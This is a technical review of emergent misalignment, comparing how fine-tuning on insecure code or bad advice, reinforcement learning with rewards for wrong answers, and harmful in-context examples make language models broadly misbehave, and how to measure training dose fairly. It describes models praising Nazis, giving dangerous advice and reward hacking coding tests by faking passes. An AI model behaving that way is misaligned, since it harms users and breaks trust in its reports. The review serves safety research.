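# Comparing misalignment from supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and in-context examples at matched dose

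## The three routes to misalignment and what a fair comparison must hold fixed

Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model learns, or sees in its prompt, one narrow kind of bad behavior and then misbehaves on unrelated questions. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may start praising dictators or recommending crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers have produced the effect by training a model on bad answers, by rewarding it for bad answers, and by putting bad answers into its prompt. They have published rates for all three methods, but the rates come from different models, amounts of training, test questions and graders. Before concluding that one method does more damage than another, we have to work out which rates can be compared.

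### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as 6,000 user requests for Python code, each with an answer that contains a security hole. The users never ask for the hole and the assistant never warns them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors.

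The experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, the educational version, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. The educational control is more informative because its answers are the same as in the harmful dataset and only the apparent intent behind them differs. Betley and colleagues' explanation was that an assistant that provides insecure code on request need not be malicious, whereas one that inserts it without being asked looks malicious.

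This control is less clean than it first looked. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in text resembling the educational requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% under the same wrapping. On a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version, so the educational version led to more misalignment, if anything. The contrast therefore holds for GPT-4o on standard questions but can't be assumed for every model.

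*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of emergent misalignment. Both the question and the harmful content of the answer must lie outside the training domain, and the change must not be simply a loss of ability. The results in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) support a stricter definition. Hao and Andrews trained a small model on several benign real-life datasets, and it still showed "emergent misalignment" on the usual evaluation. After reading the answers by hand, they concluded that the evaluation overestimates the effect because it counts several types of response that are not emergent.

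### What goes in, what changes, what remains

Supervised fine-tuning starts from questions with ready-made answers. Training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the given answer by reducing a loss equal to −Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens). The answers normally come from somewhere other than the model's ordinary behavior, which makes the training "off-policy". For instance, Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write wrong advice, then trained GPT-4o on that advice with the instructions removed. Training changes either all of the model's weights or a small set of added ones, known as a LoRA adapter. The examples are not in the prompt at test time, so they affect the model's answers only through the changed weights.

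In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer to a question and receives a score, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training on the model's own output like this is called "on-policy". Wang and colleagues did this with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, using another model as a grader that rewarded vulnerable code or inaccurate advice. They point out that a score carries far less information than a full written answer, and they take the misalignment that still appears as a sign that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Misalignment can also appear when the reward is not meant to encourage bad behavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes coding tasks with deliberate loopholes, where a program can pass by exiting with a success code before the tests run, or by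 rewriting the test report to show "passed". The model there learns to cheat, which is a different narrow behavior from giving bad medical advice. As with fine-tuning, the weights stay changed, and the grader is absent when the model is tested for misalignment.

The in-context route leaves the model's weights unchanged. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, fill the prompt with eight questions and harmful answers about finance or extreme sports, followed by a question from a broad test set for the model to answer. Removing the eight examples restores the starting model.

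This last point creates an asymmetry between the routes. With in-context examples, the bad behavior is always in the prompt when the model answers the test question, but after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, testers usually ask the question by itself. The educational GPT-4.1 models above looked aligned until something in the prompt resembled their training data, so a comparison that gives only one route this kind of reminder partly measures the effect of the prompts.

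### Dose, rates and breadth

Dose means how much of the intervention a model received. For in-context examples, the natural unit is the number of examples, or "shots". For training, it could be examples, tokens or gradient steps (a gradient step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch of examples). The same number of examples can give very different numbers of steps. With 6,000 examples, the batch size of 4 that Dubiński and colleagues used gives 1,500 steps, while the batch size of 64 that Wang and colleagues used gives about 94. For reinforcement learning, the unit could be questions, steps or the reward gained. Eight shots can't be converted into some number of fine-tuning examples, but researchers can instead measure the effect of each dose and compare models in which the narrow behavior is equally strong.

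That requires two rates. The in-domain rate is the share of bad answers on questions of the kind that induced the behavior, and the out-of-domain rate is the share on questions of other kinds. Researchers have to decide where to draw the line between them. Domingues and colleagues count a request for malware as in-domain for a model trained on insecure code, even though it looks like a general safety question, and they drop every test item whose subject matches the training data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* by separating the topic of a question from its task. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance, sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique, summarization), trained a model on one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve. Misalignment carried over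 to new topics more easily than to new tasks. The misalignment of a model trained on bad medical advice can therefore look very broad if the test consists of requests for advice on other topics, and much narrower if it consists of passages to summarize.

Both rates also need a baseline. A version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% on Wang and colleagues' misalignment test before anyone had trained it on anything bad. Domingues and colleagues correct for this by dividing the increase by the room that was left for one:

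(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% then counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% counts as 0.2. This correction is debatable, since both models give 20 more bad answers per hundred, but some correction is necessary when the starting models differ.

Breadth is how far misbehavior extends beyond the domain that induced it, given its strength within that domain. Papers use this idea in at least three senses, which can give conflicting results. For example, model A might give bad answers to 80% of in-domain questions and 20% of out-of-domain questions, while model B does so for 20% and 10%.

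- **Raw out-of-domain rate.** Model A is broader, at 20% against 10%.
- **Out-of-domain rate relative to the in-domain rate.** Model B is broader, because half of its in-domain misbehavior carries over and only a quarter of model A's does.
- **Number of topics or tasks affected.** The two pairs of rates cannot settle this. Model A's bad answers might all concern money, while model B's might be spread thinly over everything.

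The raw rate is what matters to someone worried about harm from a particular model. The relative rate is more relevant for comparing routes, since a heavier dose will usually raise the raw rate whatever the route. For example, Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks, each with two valid answers, one of which they labeled "misaligned". Tasks that the model had learned well spread misalignment to other domains much more than tasks it had learned poorly. The pattern weakened but remained when they divided by the misalignment rate in the training domain, so part of the difference in spread reflected stronger misalignment in that domain. However, the relative rate becomes very noisy when the in-domain rate is close to zero.

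Counting topics or behaviors catches misbehavior that both rates miss. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in 104 fine-tuned models. They also gave each model the eight questions that most studies take from Betley and colleagues. Among pairs of models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions but had become more discriminatory.

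### What differs between published experiments

Most but not all studies count an answer as misaligned if a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence. The table compares four experiments, including one from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models.

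| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning | Wang and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | In-context examples |
| Starting model | GPT-4o and 12 open models | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Data | Mainly insecure code | Insecure code; wrong advice in eight fields | Questions on code, health, law and car maintenance | Harmful finance and sports advice |
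| Amount | 5,400 examples, 43 gradient steps | 6,000 examples | 6,000 questions | 8 examples |
| Stopping rule | One pass through the data | One pass; earlier if answers become very incoherent | Last checkpoint under a limit on incoherent answers | None needed |
| Test questions | 240 sentences to complete | 44 questions | 44 questions | 64 questions |
| Test context | Sentence opening alone | Question alone | Question alone | Question after the harmful examples |
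| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5, scale of 0 to 10 | GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5 | GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, scale of 0 to 100 |

A difference in any one of these rows can change the result a lot. For example, the original insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein suspect a selection effect, since the eight were picked afterwards for showing interesting behavior. The starting model can matter even more. Only 2 of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became misaligned consistently, so a study that used one of the others would have reported that the route has no effect. Because of this problem, Nadaf does not compare rates from different question sets, and compares each result only with its own control. That is safe, but it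 means the routes can't be compared unless someone runs them under shared conditions.

Of the studies in the table, Wang and colleagues' comes closest to a fair comparison, because both of its routes use the same questions and judge. But the routes start from different models, one a chat model and the other a reasoning model, and use different rules for when to stop.

### Three reported differences

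Misalignment rates look lower with in-context examples than with fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier in-context work that found rates of 2 to 17% for medical and security examples and zero for insecure code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the same insecure code gave 20%. However, Liu and colleagues got increases of 30 percentage points or more from eight in-context examples on a newer model, so the gap may reflect the models as much as the route.

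Safety training of the starting model seems to matter under reinforcement learning but not under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had skipped safety training, and the versions without it became clearly more misaligned only under reinforcement learning. They suspect that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own answers. But *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* covers 11 models in three training environments and reports that the direction of the effect depended on the environment's design.

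On-policy training also seems to change a model less than off-policy training does. The usual measure is KL divergence, or how far one model's distribution over answers lies from another's. In *RL's Razor* (2025), on-policy methods reached the same performance on a new task as off-policy ones with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. However, the task was answering science questions, and the training was not meant to make the model misbehave. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) argues that such comparisons change many things at once. In its experiments on models learning from a stronger teacher model, which varied the source of the answers and the learning rate (the size of each update) separately, the learning rate determined how much the model forgot. If the same holds for misalignment, part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning may come from the learning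 rates people use with it.

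## Supervised fine-tuning: examples, tokens, gradient steps and learning rate

How much fine-tuning a model gets depends on more than the learning rate. A paper can also state its dose in examples, answer tokens, passes over the data or gradient steps. Two papers can match on one of these units and differ on another by a factor of thirty or more.

### What the loss counts

Take a dataset of N examples, where example i is a question q_i with an answer of T_i tokens, and let T be the total number of answer tokens. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss

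L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ_i Σ_t log p_θ(a_i,t | q_i, a_i,1 … a_i,t−1)

where θ stands for the model's weights and a_i,t for token t of answer i. The sum covers answer tokens only. Schreiber and Goldstein, Nadaf, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, all leave the tokens of the question out of it, so longer questions add no terms to the loss.

Training splits the data into batches of B examples. Each gradient step uses one batch to change the weights:

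θ_new = θ_old − η · u

Here u is the direction that the optimizer computes from the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. T is the number of terms in the loss. After E passes over N distinct examples in batches of B, the model has taken S = E × N / B steps, each of which updates the weights once.

Answer length can matter even when the number of examples is the same. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice until it was misaligned, then on safe answers to the same questions. Only 40 safe examples seemed to restore alignment, and the model stayed aligned even when they resumed training on the risky data. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, the risky data made the model misaligned again, and most of the apparent rapid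 recovery disappeared. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra tokens from that of the long answers' more elaborate style. Style is a plausible explanation, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment from putting the same content in a different format.

Extra passes over the same data add gradient steps without adding examples, and they can change how misaligned the model becomes. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice, with a penalty on strengthening 20 internal features linked to misalignment. The strongest penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 2.8% after one pass. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties.

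Models may also learn less from steps on repeated examples than from steps on new ones. In an experiment unrelated to misalignment, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) compared a million steps on fresh problems with a million steps on a smaller set repeated ten times. The models learned the general rule earlier and more reliably from fresh problems.

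### Nearly equal data, 35 times the steps

The original insecure-code experiment made one pass over 6,000 examples in batches of 4, which took 1,500 steps. Schreiber and Goldstein held out 600 examples for validation and trained on the other 5,400 in batches of 128, which took 43 steps, counting the partly filled last batch. They used 10% fewer examples than the original experiment but took about 1/35 as many steps.

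The learning rate can widen or close this gap. Most fine-tuning uses the optimizer Adam or a close relative, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Nadaf calculates that on the first step, a weight with gradient g changes by −η · g / (|g| + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, so it moves by almost exactly η in one direction or the other. The first step is therefore about as long with a batch of 128 as with a batch of 4, though less noisy.

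Later steps also tend to move each weight by about η at most, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps is a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. At equal learning rates, this limit is 35 times as high for 1,500 steps as for 43, so the 43-step run would need 35 times the learning rate to match it. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Here that means a factor of √(128/4) ≈ 5.7, which still leaves a sixfold difference. Weights usually move much less than the limit, because steps computed from small, noisy batches partly cancel out.

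Over the same number of steps, a learning rate that falls linearly to zero adds up to half as much as a constant one with the same peak, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu halved a constant learning rate to match a decaying one.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, followed the original settings for GPT-4o and also trained several open models. The table lists their recipes alongside the others, with steps calculated for one pass.

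| Recipe | Examples | Batch size | Steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o experiment | 6,000 | 4 | 1,500 | 2 × provider's default |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o | 6,000 | 64 | 94 | 0.2 × provider's default |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, open models | 5,400 | 128 | 43 | Set for each model; no values given |
| Costa and Vicente, open models on code | 6,000 | 4 | 1,500 | 0.0002, falling linearly |
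| Costa and Vicente, open models on finance or sports | 6,000 | 16 | 375 | 0.00001, falling linearly |

The original GPT-4o experiment used 1,500 steps at a learning-rate multiplier of 2, while Wang and colleagues used 94 steps at a multiplier of 0.2. If the provider's default learning rate was the same in both cases, steps times learning rate was about 160 times larger in the original experiment. Both recipes made GPT-4o misaligned, so misalignment can't simply rise in proportion to this product. The product differs 80-fold between Costa and Vicente's two recipes, and they warn that contrasts between their datasets may partly reflect the settings.

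More steps can also leave too few usable answers to measure misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the largest effect of any model in Schreiber and Goldstein's 43-step experiment. When Costa and Vicente trained the same model on insecure code with their 1,500-step recipe, it answered most general questions with code. Only 18 of its 240 answers were fit to score, and its coherence fell from 96 to 7 out of 100. Secure code did nearly as much damage, lowering coherence to 28, so they dropped the model from their main analysis. Both teams had made one pass over the insecure-code data, so the number of passes alone could not have predicted such different results.

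### When misalignment appears during training

Schreiber and Goldstein tracked misalignment during training. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained the open models with two random seeds. Because any fine-tuning can erode alignment a little, they counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version. GPT-4o met this standard. Among the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met it with both seeds, and three others met it with only one.

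The effect grew with model size (r = 0.67 over 13 models), and only models above 200 billion parameters were consistently misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a couple of very large models could be driving this correlation. The apparent size threshold is specific to insecure code. All 12 open models became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice, although the correlation with size was even stronger (r = 0.90).

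For the open models, they saved about eight checkpoints per run and tested each for insecure code and for misalignment elsewhere. They measured task progress as the share of the total drop in code security that had already occurred. For each of the seven runs that ended up misaligned, the table gives the last checkpoint at which the insecure and secure versions did not differ significantly in alignment.

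| Model and seed | Last safe step | Examples seen by then | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 1,024 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 1,024 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 4,608 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 3,072 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 1,536 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 32 | 4,096 | 100.0% |
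| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 3,584 | 87.2% |

On average, these models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is a product of overtraining and that stopping early avoids it. DeepSeek-V3.1 fits this well. It had learned almost everything about writing insecure code by step 8, when its alignment gap was still undetectable, but the gap reached 3 or 4 points out of 10 by the end of training. Two of its checkpoints could therefore write equally insecure code but behave very differently outside that task.

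The number of steps is a poor predictor of when a model will become misaligned. The same model trained on the same data became misaligned after step 24 with one seed and after step 12 with the other. Three of the seven runs were safe until step 28 or later, close to the end of training. Some of the models that never became misaligned might therefore have done so with a few dozen more steps, so the dose may partly explain the "2 of 12" result. The checkpoints counted as safe may also be somewhat misaligned, since a real difference can fail to reach statistical significance. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped Qwen3-235B system prompts that encouraged bad behavior, 43 to 48% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the version trained on secure code.

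With medical advice, the last safe checkpoint came much earlier, between steps 1 and 4 in 11 of the 12 models; the other had none. By then the models had made on average only 38.6% of their eventual progress, which Schreiber and Goldstein here measured by training loss. So four steps on medical advice can have an effect that 36 steps on insecure code do not. Part of this difference is probably because many of the test items concern safety and harm, which reckless medical advice teaches directly.

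### Changing only the learning rate

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide the intermediate checkpoints Schreiber and Goldstein needed, so for GPT-4o they lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. This shrank the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions from 2.38 to 0.56 points, a 76.5% reduction in misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task. The two runs would have the same dose if it were measured only in examples, tokens or passes.

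They tried only one reduced rate, so the comparison covers two learning rates and doesn't show where between them misalignment begins. Costa and Vicente saw alignment fall at both 0.0002, on insecure code, and 0.00001, on harmful advice. But they also changed the data and the batch size, so their results can't isolate the effect of learning rate.

### Training loss as a measure of dose

Researchers can also measure dose by how well the model has fitted the training data. Zhang and colleagues plotted training loss against alignment on unrelated questions for several combinations of model and dataset. In most cases, misalignment grew as the loss fell. They then looked for exceptions, hoping to find a way for a model to learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* covers 29 learning schedules, all for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial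 advice. Some lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, with or without restarts, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

None of the schedules gave clearly better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. Zhang and colleagues compared the alignment scores of pairs of runs in which one had both lower loss and better alignment. The largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on the 24 prompts from the original study, but only about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. On random subsets of 24 of those questions, it was around 15 points, so the large differences on short tests are mostly noise. Across the 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84.

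*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that ordinary fine-tuning tends to make a model bad in general, rather than only in the training domain, because the general solution reaches a lower loss and is more stable under small disturbances. The model learned the narrow solution only when the training objective included a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

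Penalties of this kind also make loss an unreliable guide to misalignment. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, a moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21% while the loss on the financial advice rose only slightly. Training loss is therefore a reasonable measure of dose for ordinary fine-tuning of one model on one dataset, which is all that the 29 schedules covered. It can't be compared across datasets, because some text is easier to predict whatever its moral content, or across models that tokenize text differently.

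DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment kept growing after it had learned the task, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the link. A model that already writes insecure code every time can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident of the exact wording, so the loss may reflect training that the task score no longer shows.

### How early the effect forms

Nadaf found signs of the effect much earlier. For each of a set of unrelated questions, Nadaf compared the log-probabilities of one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length. The gradient of this difference shows how far the first training step would push the model toward the misaligned answer. Nadaf then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and measured the actual shift at six checkpoints. The questions with the largest predicted shifts tended to move most, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, and this held through step 375. The slope of the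 relationship was practically the same at step 20 as at step 375, so almost all of the part of the shift that the first step predicts had formed by step 20.

The forecast from one gradient step mostly identifies questions on which any training easily moves the model's answers, so it does not establish how misaligned the model will become. The predictions from insecure code and from its educational version correlated at 0.99 across groups of questions, and a first step on harmless chat data pointed toward the misaligned answers slightly more than one on insecure code. Misalignment can also seem to arrive late. The starting model's log-probability for the aligned answer was 79 nats higher on average than for the misaligned one (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability), so a large shift can take place before any misaligned answer appears in a sample.

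Nadaf also held the dose fixed in tokens, at 230,447 per run, and varied how many domains the bad data came from. A mixture of four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats. Training a separate adapter on each domain's share of the data and adding the four together raised it by 115.6 nats. The 12.6-nat difference suggests that bad examples from different domains reinforce each other during training. However, a harmless mixture of the same size and variety produced an increase of 115.2 nats, so most of the increase has nothing to do with bad content. The result also reversed under a different measure. When Nadaf subtracted the change in the aligned answers, the mixture scored 9.2 nats below the combined adapters.

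The models' actual answers don't establish that spreading bad data across more domains makes a model worse. After training on four domains, 26.9% of answers were misaligned, against an average of 15.4% for single domains, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). A mixture of only code and finance reached 41.0%. Training on 230,447 tokens can clearly produce quite different amounts of misalignment depending on what the tokens contain.

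### Choosing a unit and reporting it

None of the five units predicts misalignment by itself. Counts of examples, tokens, passes and steps leave out the effect of the learning rate. Steps and learning rate together describe the training better, but they constrain the result only loosely, as the 160-fold difference between two successful GPT-4o recipes shows. Within one model and dataset, training loss is the best-supported predictor. To compare datasets, or to compare fine-tuning with other routes to misalignment, researchers need to measure the model's behavior.

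A paper should report enough for others to reconstruct the dose: the exact starting model, the number of distinct examples and answer tokens, the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the number of steps, the optimizer, and the learning rate with its schedule. Even a small omission can lead readers to misjudge the dose. Rao and colleagues give a batch size of 2, which would mean 3,000 steps for 6,000 examples. But each training phase lasted about 700 steps, and they equate five steps with 40 examples. Each step must therefore have used about eight examples, probably because the software combined four small batches before each update.

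For LoRA adapters, papers also need to give the rank and the scaling factor α, because the standard method multiplies the adapter's output by α divided by the rank. If Rao and colleagues used this method, their multiplier was 256 in one setup and 2 in another, so their similar learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00001 do not imply similar training. For commercial services, a learning rate reported as a multiple of the default is informative only if the default is known.

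A model's dose is the training it received up to the checkpoint that the researchers tested. Wang and colleagues switched to earlier checkpoints when a model became very incoherent, so for those models 6,000 examples is an upper limit. A paper should name the checkpoint, explain the choice, and give the loss and the in-domain rate at that point for every seed.

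## Reinforcement learning: what the reward delivers and when it stops

Two reinforcement learning runs with the same number of steps can contain very different amounts of training. The model writes its own answers during training, and a gradient step changes the weights only if some of those answers score better than others. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset contains a fixed number of answers, and all of them affect the weights.

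### One update, step by step

The open-model experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. For each question, it works like this:

1. The current model writes K answers, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A test program or a grader model gives each answer i a reward r_i.
3. The training program computes the mean m and the standard deviation s of the K rewards.
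4. Each answer gets an advantage A_i = (r_i − m) / s.
5. The program moves the weights θ in the direction (1/K) Σ_i A_i ∇ log p_θ(answer_i | question), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

The last step makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses essentially the same formula, with a weight of +1 on every answer in its training data. Most GRPO implementations also limit the size of each update, and some add a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model.

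Suppose the model writes eight answers, and two get a reward of 1 while six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each rewarded answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each of the others has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update pushes each rewarded answer up three times as hard as it pushes each of the others down, and the eight advantages sum to zero.

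Now suppose all eight answers earn the reward. The mean is 1, so every difference from the mean is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if none of the eight earns the reward, so only groups with mixed results contribute to the update.

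Dividing by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages in any mixed group of eight add up to eight, whether two answers earned the reward or seven did. With seven, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. The division also removes the size of the difference between rewards. If a grader scores answers from 1 to 10, a group with six 9s and two 10s produces the same advantages as a group with six 0s and two 1s. A graded reward can therefore keep changing the model when all of its answers already score near the top, whereas a yes-or-no reward stops once every answer in the group earns it.

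### Why steps and tokens mislead

Let p be the chance that an answer earns a yes-or-no reward. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that a group of K answers gives no update with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K, the chance that all K get the same reward. In the version of GRPO they analyze, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected squared size of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), so it peaks at p = 1/2 and vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. With the division, each mixed group, meaning one with both rewarded and unrewarded answers, still gives a full-strength update, and training slows mainly because mixed groups become rare.

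The reward also limits how much the model can learn about the grader's criteria. A yes-or-no reward carries −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per answer, which is at most one bit. The table gives both quantities for groups of eight.

| Chance that an answer earns the reward | Groups that give no update | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 10.0% | 0.81 |
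| 50% | 0.8% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 43.0% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 92.3% | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.01 |

If a paper reports only the number of steps, a hundred steps at p = 50% look the same as a hundred steps at p = 99.9%, even though nearly all of the groups in the second case provide no training signal. Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer and the grader still returns only one bit.

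Written answers carry much more information than a reward does. If a model's average loss on a 200-token answer is 1 nat per token, the answer carries about 290 bits. Most of those bits concern wording and facts rather than whether to behave badly, so they don't make fine-tuning 290 times as effective at spreading misalignment. But because of this difference in information, a count of examples can't be carried over between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

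The one-bit limit applies to what the model learns about the grader, not to how far the weights move or what else changes, because the gradient of log p(answer_i) depends on the whole text of the answer. The reward determines only the sign and size of that gradient's weight in the update. Suppose a grader rewards wrong advice about car maintenance, and the two rewarded answers in a group also happen to sneer at the user. The update makes sneering more likely, although the grader never scored tone. Over many groups, accidental features like this tend to cancel out, but features that usually accompany wrong advice in the model's own writing don't. If the model tends to be contemptuous when it gives wrong advice, rewarding wrong advice will also strengthen the contempt. This is one way a narrow reward could produce broad misalignment.

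### Rewarding wrong answers in o3-mini

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of o3-mini, the ordinary model and a "helpful-only" model whose post-training had included no safety data. Both scored 0% on the 44-question misalignment test before this training. For code, health, law and car maintenance, the researchers wrote two sets of instructions for a grader, OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The grader rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice under one set, and secure code or accurate advice under the other.

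Models rewarded for accuracy or security soon reached the maximum reward and never became misaligned. Those rewarded for the opposite became more misaligned during training, but the share of unusable answers also grew. Wang and colleagues therefore reported the latest checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent answers (garbled or off-topic) and less than 15% on a looser count that also included refusals and absurd answers. Many of these models were clearly misaligned, and the helpful-only versions were substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones.

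All the runs but one eventually reached the maximum reward. In the exception, the grader rewarded ordinary o3-mini for wrong health advice, and the model collapsed. It never earned a high reward or showed any misalignment, and Wang and colleagues picked its checkpoint arbitrarily.

Safety training made little difference when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, but the two sets of experiments differ in much more than the route:

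| | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-4o, which answers directly | o3-mini, which reasons before it answers |
| How the helpful-only version came about | Post-training without safety-related requests and refusals, then rewards for answering every request | The usual post-training without safety data; the model still refuses some requests |
| Misalignment of the helpful-only version at the start | 7% | 0% |
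| Domains | Code and eight kinds of advice | Code and three kinds of advice |
| Training questions | Final version of the dataset | An earlier version |
| Kind of wrong answer | Fixed in advance, either obviously or subtly wrong | Whatever o1 scored as more inaccurate or less secure |
| Training setup | All weights, batches of 64, 0.2 × default learning rate | Internal version of OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service |
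| Checkpoint | End of one pass, or earlier if very incoherent | Latest one within the limits on incoherence |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ by definition, since the first supplies finished answers and the second scores the model's own. A better-controlled experiment could remove the other differences, which are listed in the table. The last row matters a lot because misalignment rose during the reinforcement learning runs, so choosing the latest acceptable checkpoint comes close to choosing the most misaligned usable model. Most of the fine-tuned models, by contrast, stopped training when their data ran out.

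Wang and colleagues' training curves also show misalignment emerging in far fewer steps under fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning. This would be expected if written answers carry more information, but the learning rates, batches and models differ, so we can't use the curves to calculate how many reinforcement learning steps equal one step of fine-tuning.

### What a poorer signal implies

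Wang and colleagues draw a different lesson from how little information a reward carries. They suspect that the reward brings out something the model already represents. Earlier demonstrations of emergent misalignment trained a model on detailed answers from another model that had been instructed to be wrong, so the trained model may have copied the bad behavior those instructions caused. A reward is a single number and can't pass on an attitude in this way.

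A rough calculation supports the idea. Picking one of 1,000 ready-made characters takes about 10 bits of information, so a few dozen informative rewards could be enough. Building a new character would take far more information. The models' written reasoning also supports the idea. After training on rewards for wrong advice, they mentioned personas other than ChatGPT on more of the test questions, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy" persona.

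The argument has a gap because the grader favored more inaccurate answers. The most inaccurate advice may also be the most reckless, so the reward may have directly encouraged something close to malice. The fine-tuning results are some evidence against this, since subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't imply that reinforcement learning is safer, because a weak signal may be enough to bring out a misaligned character that is already in the model.

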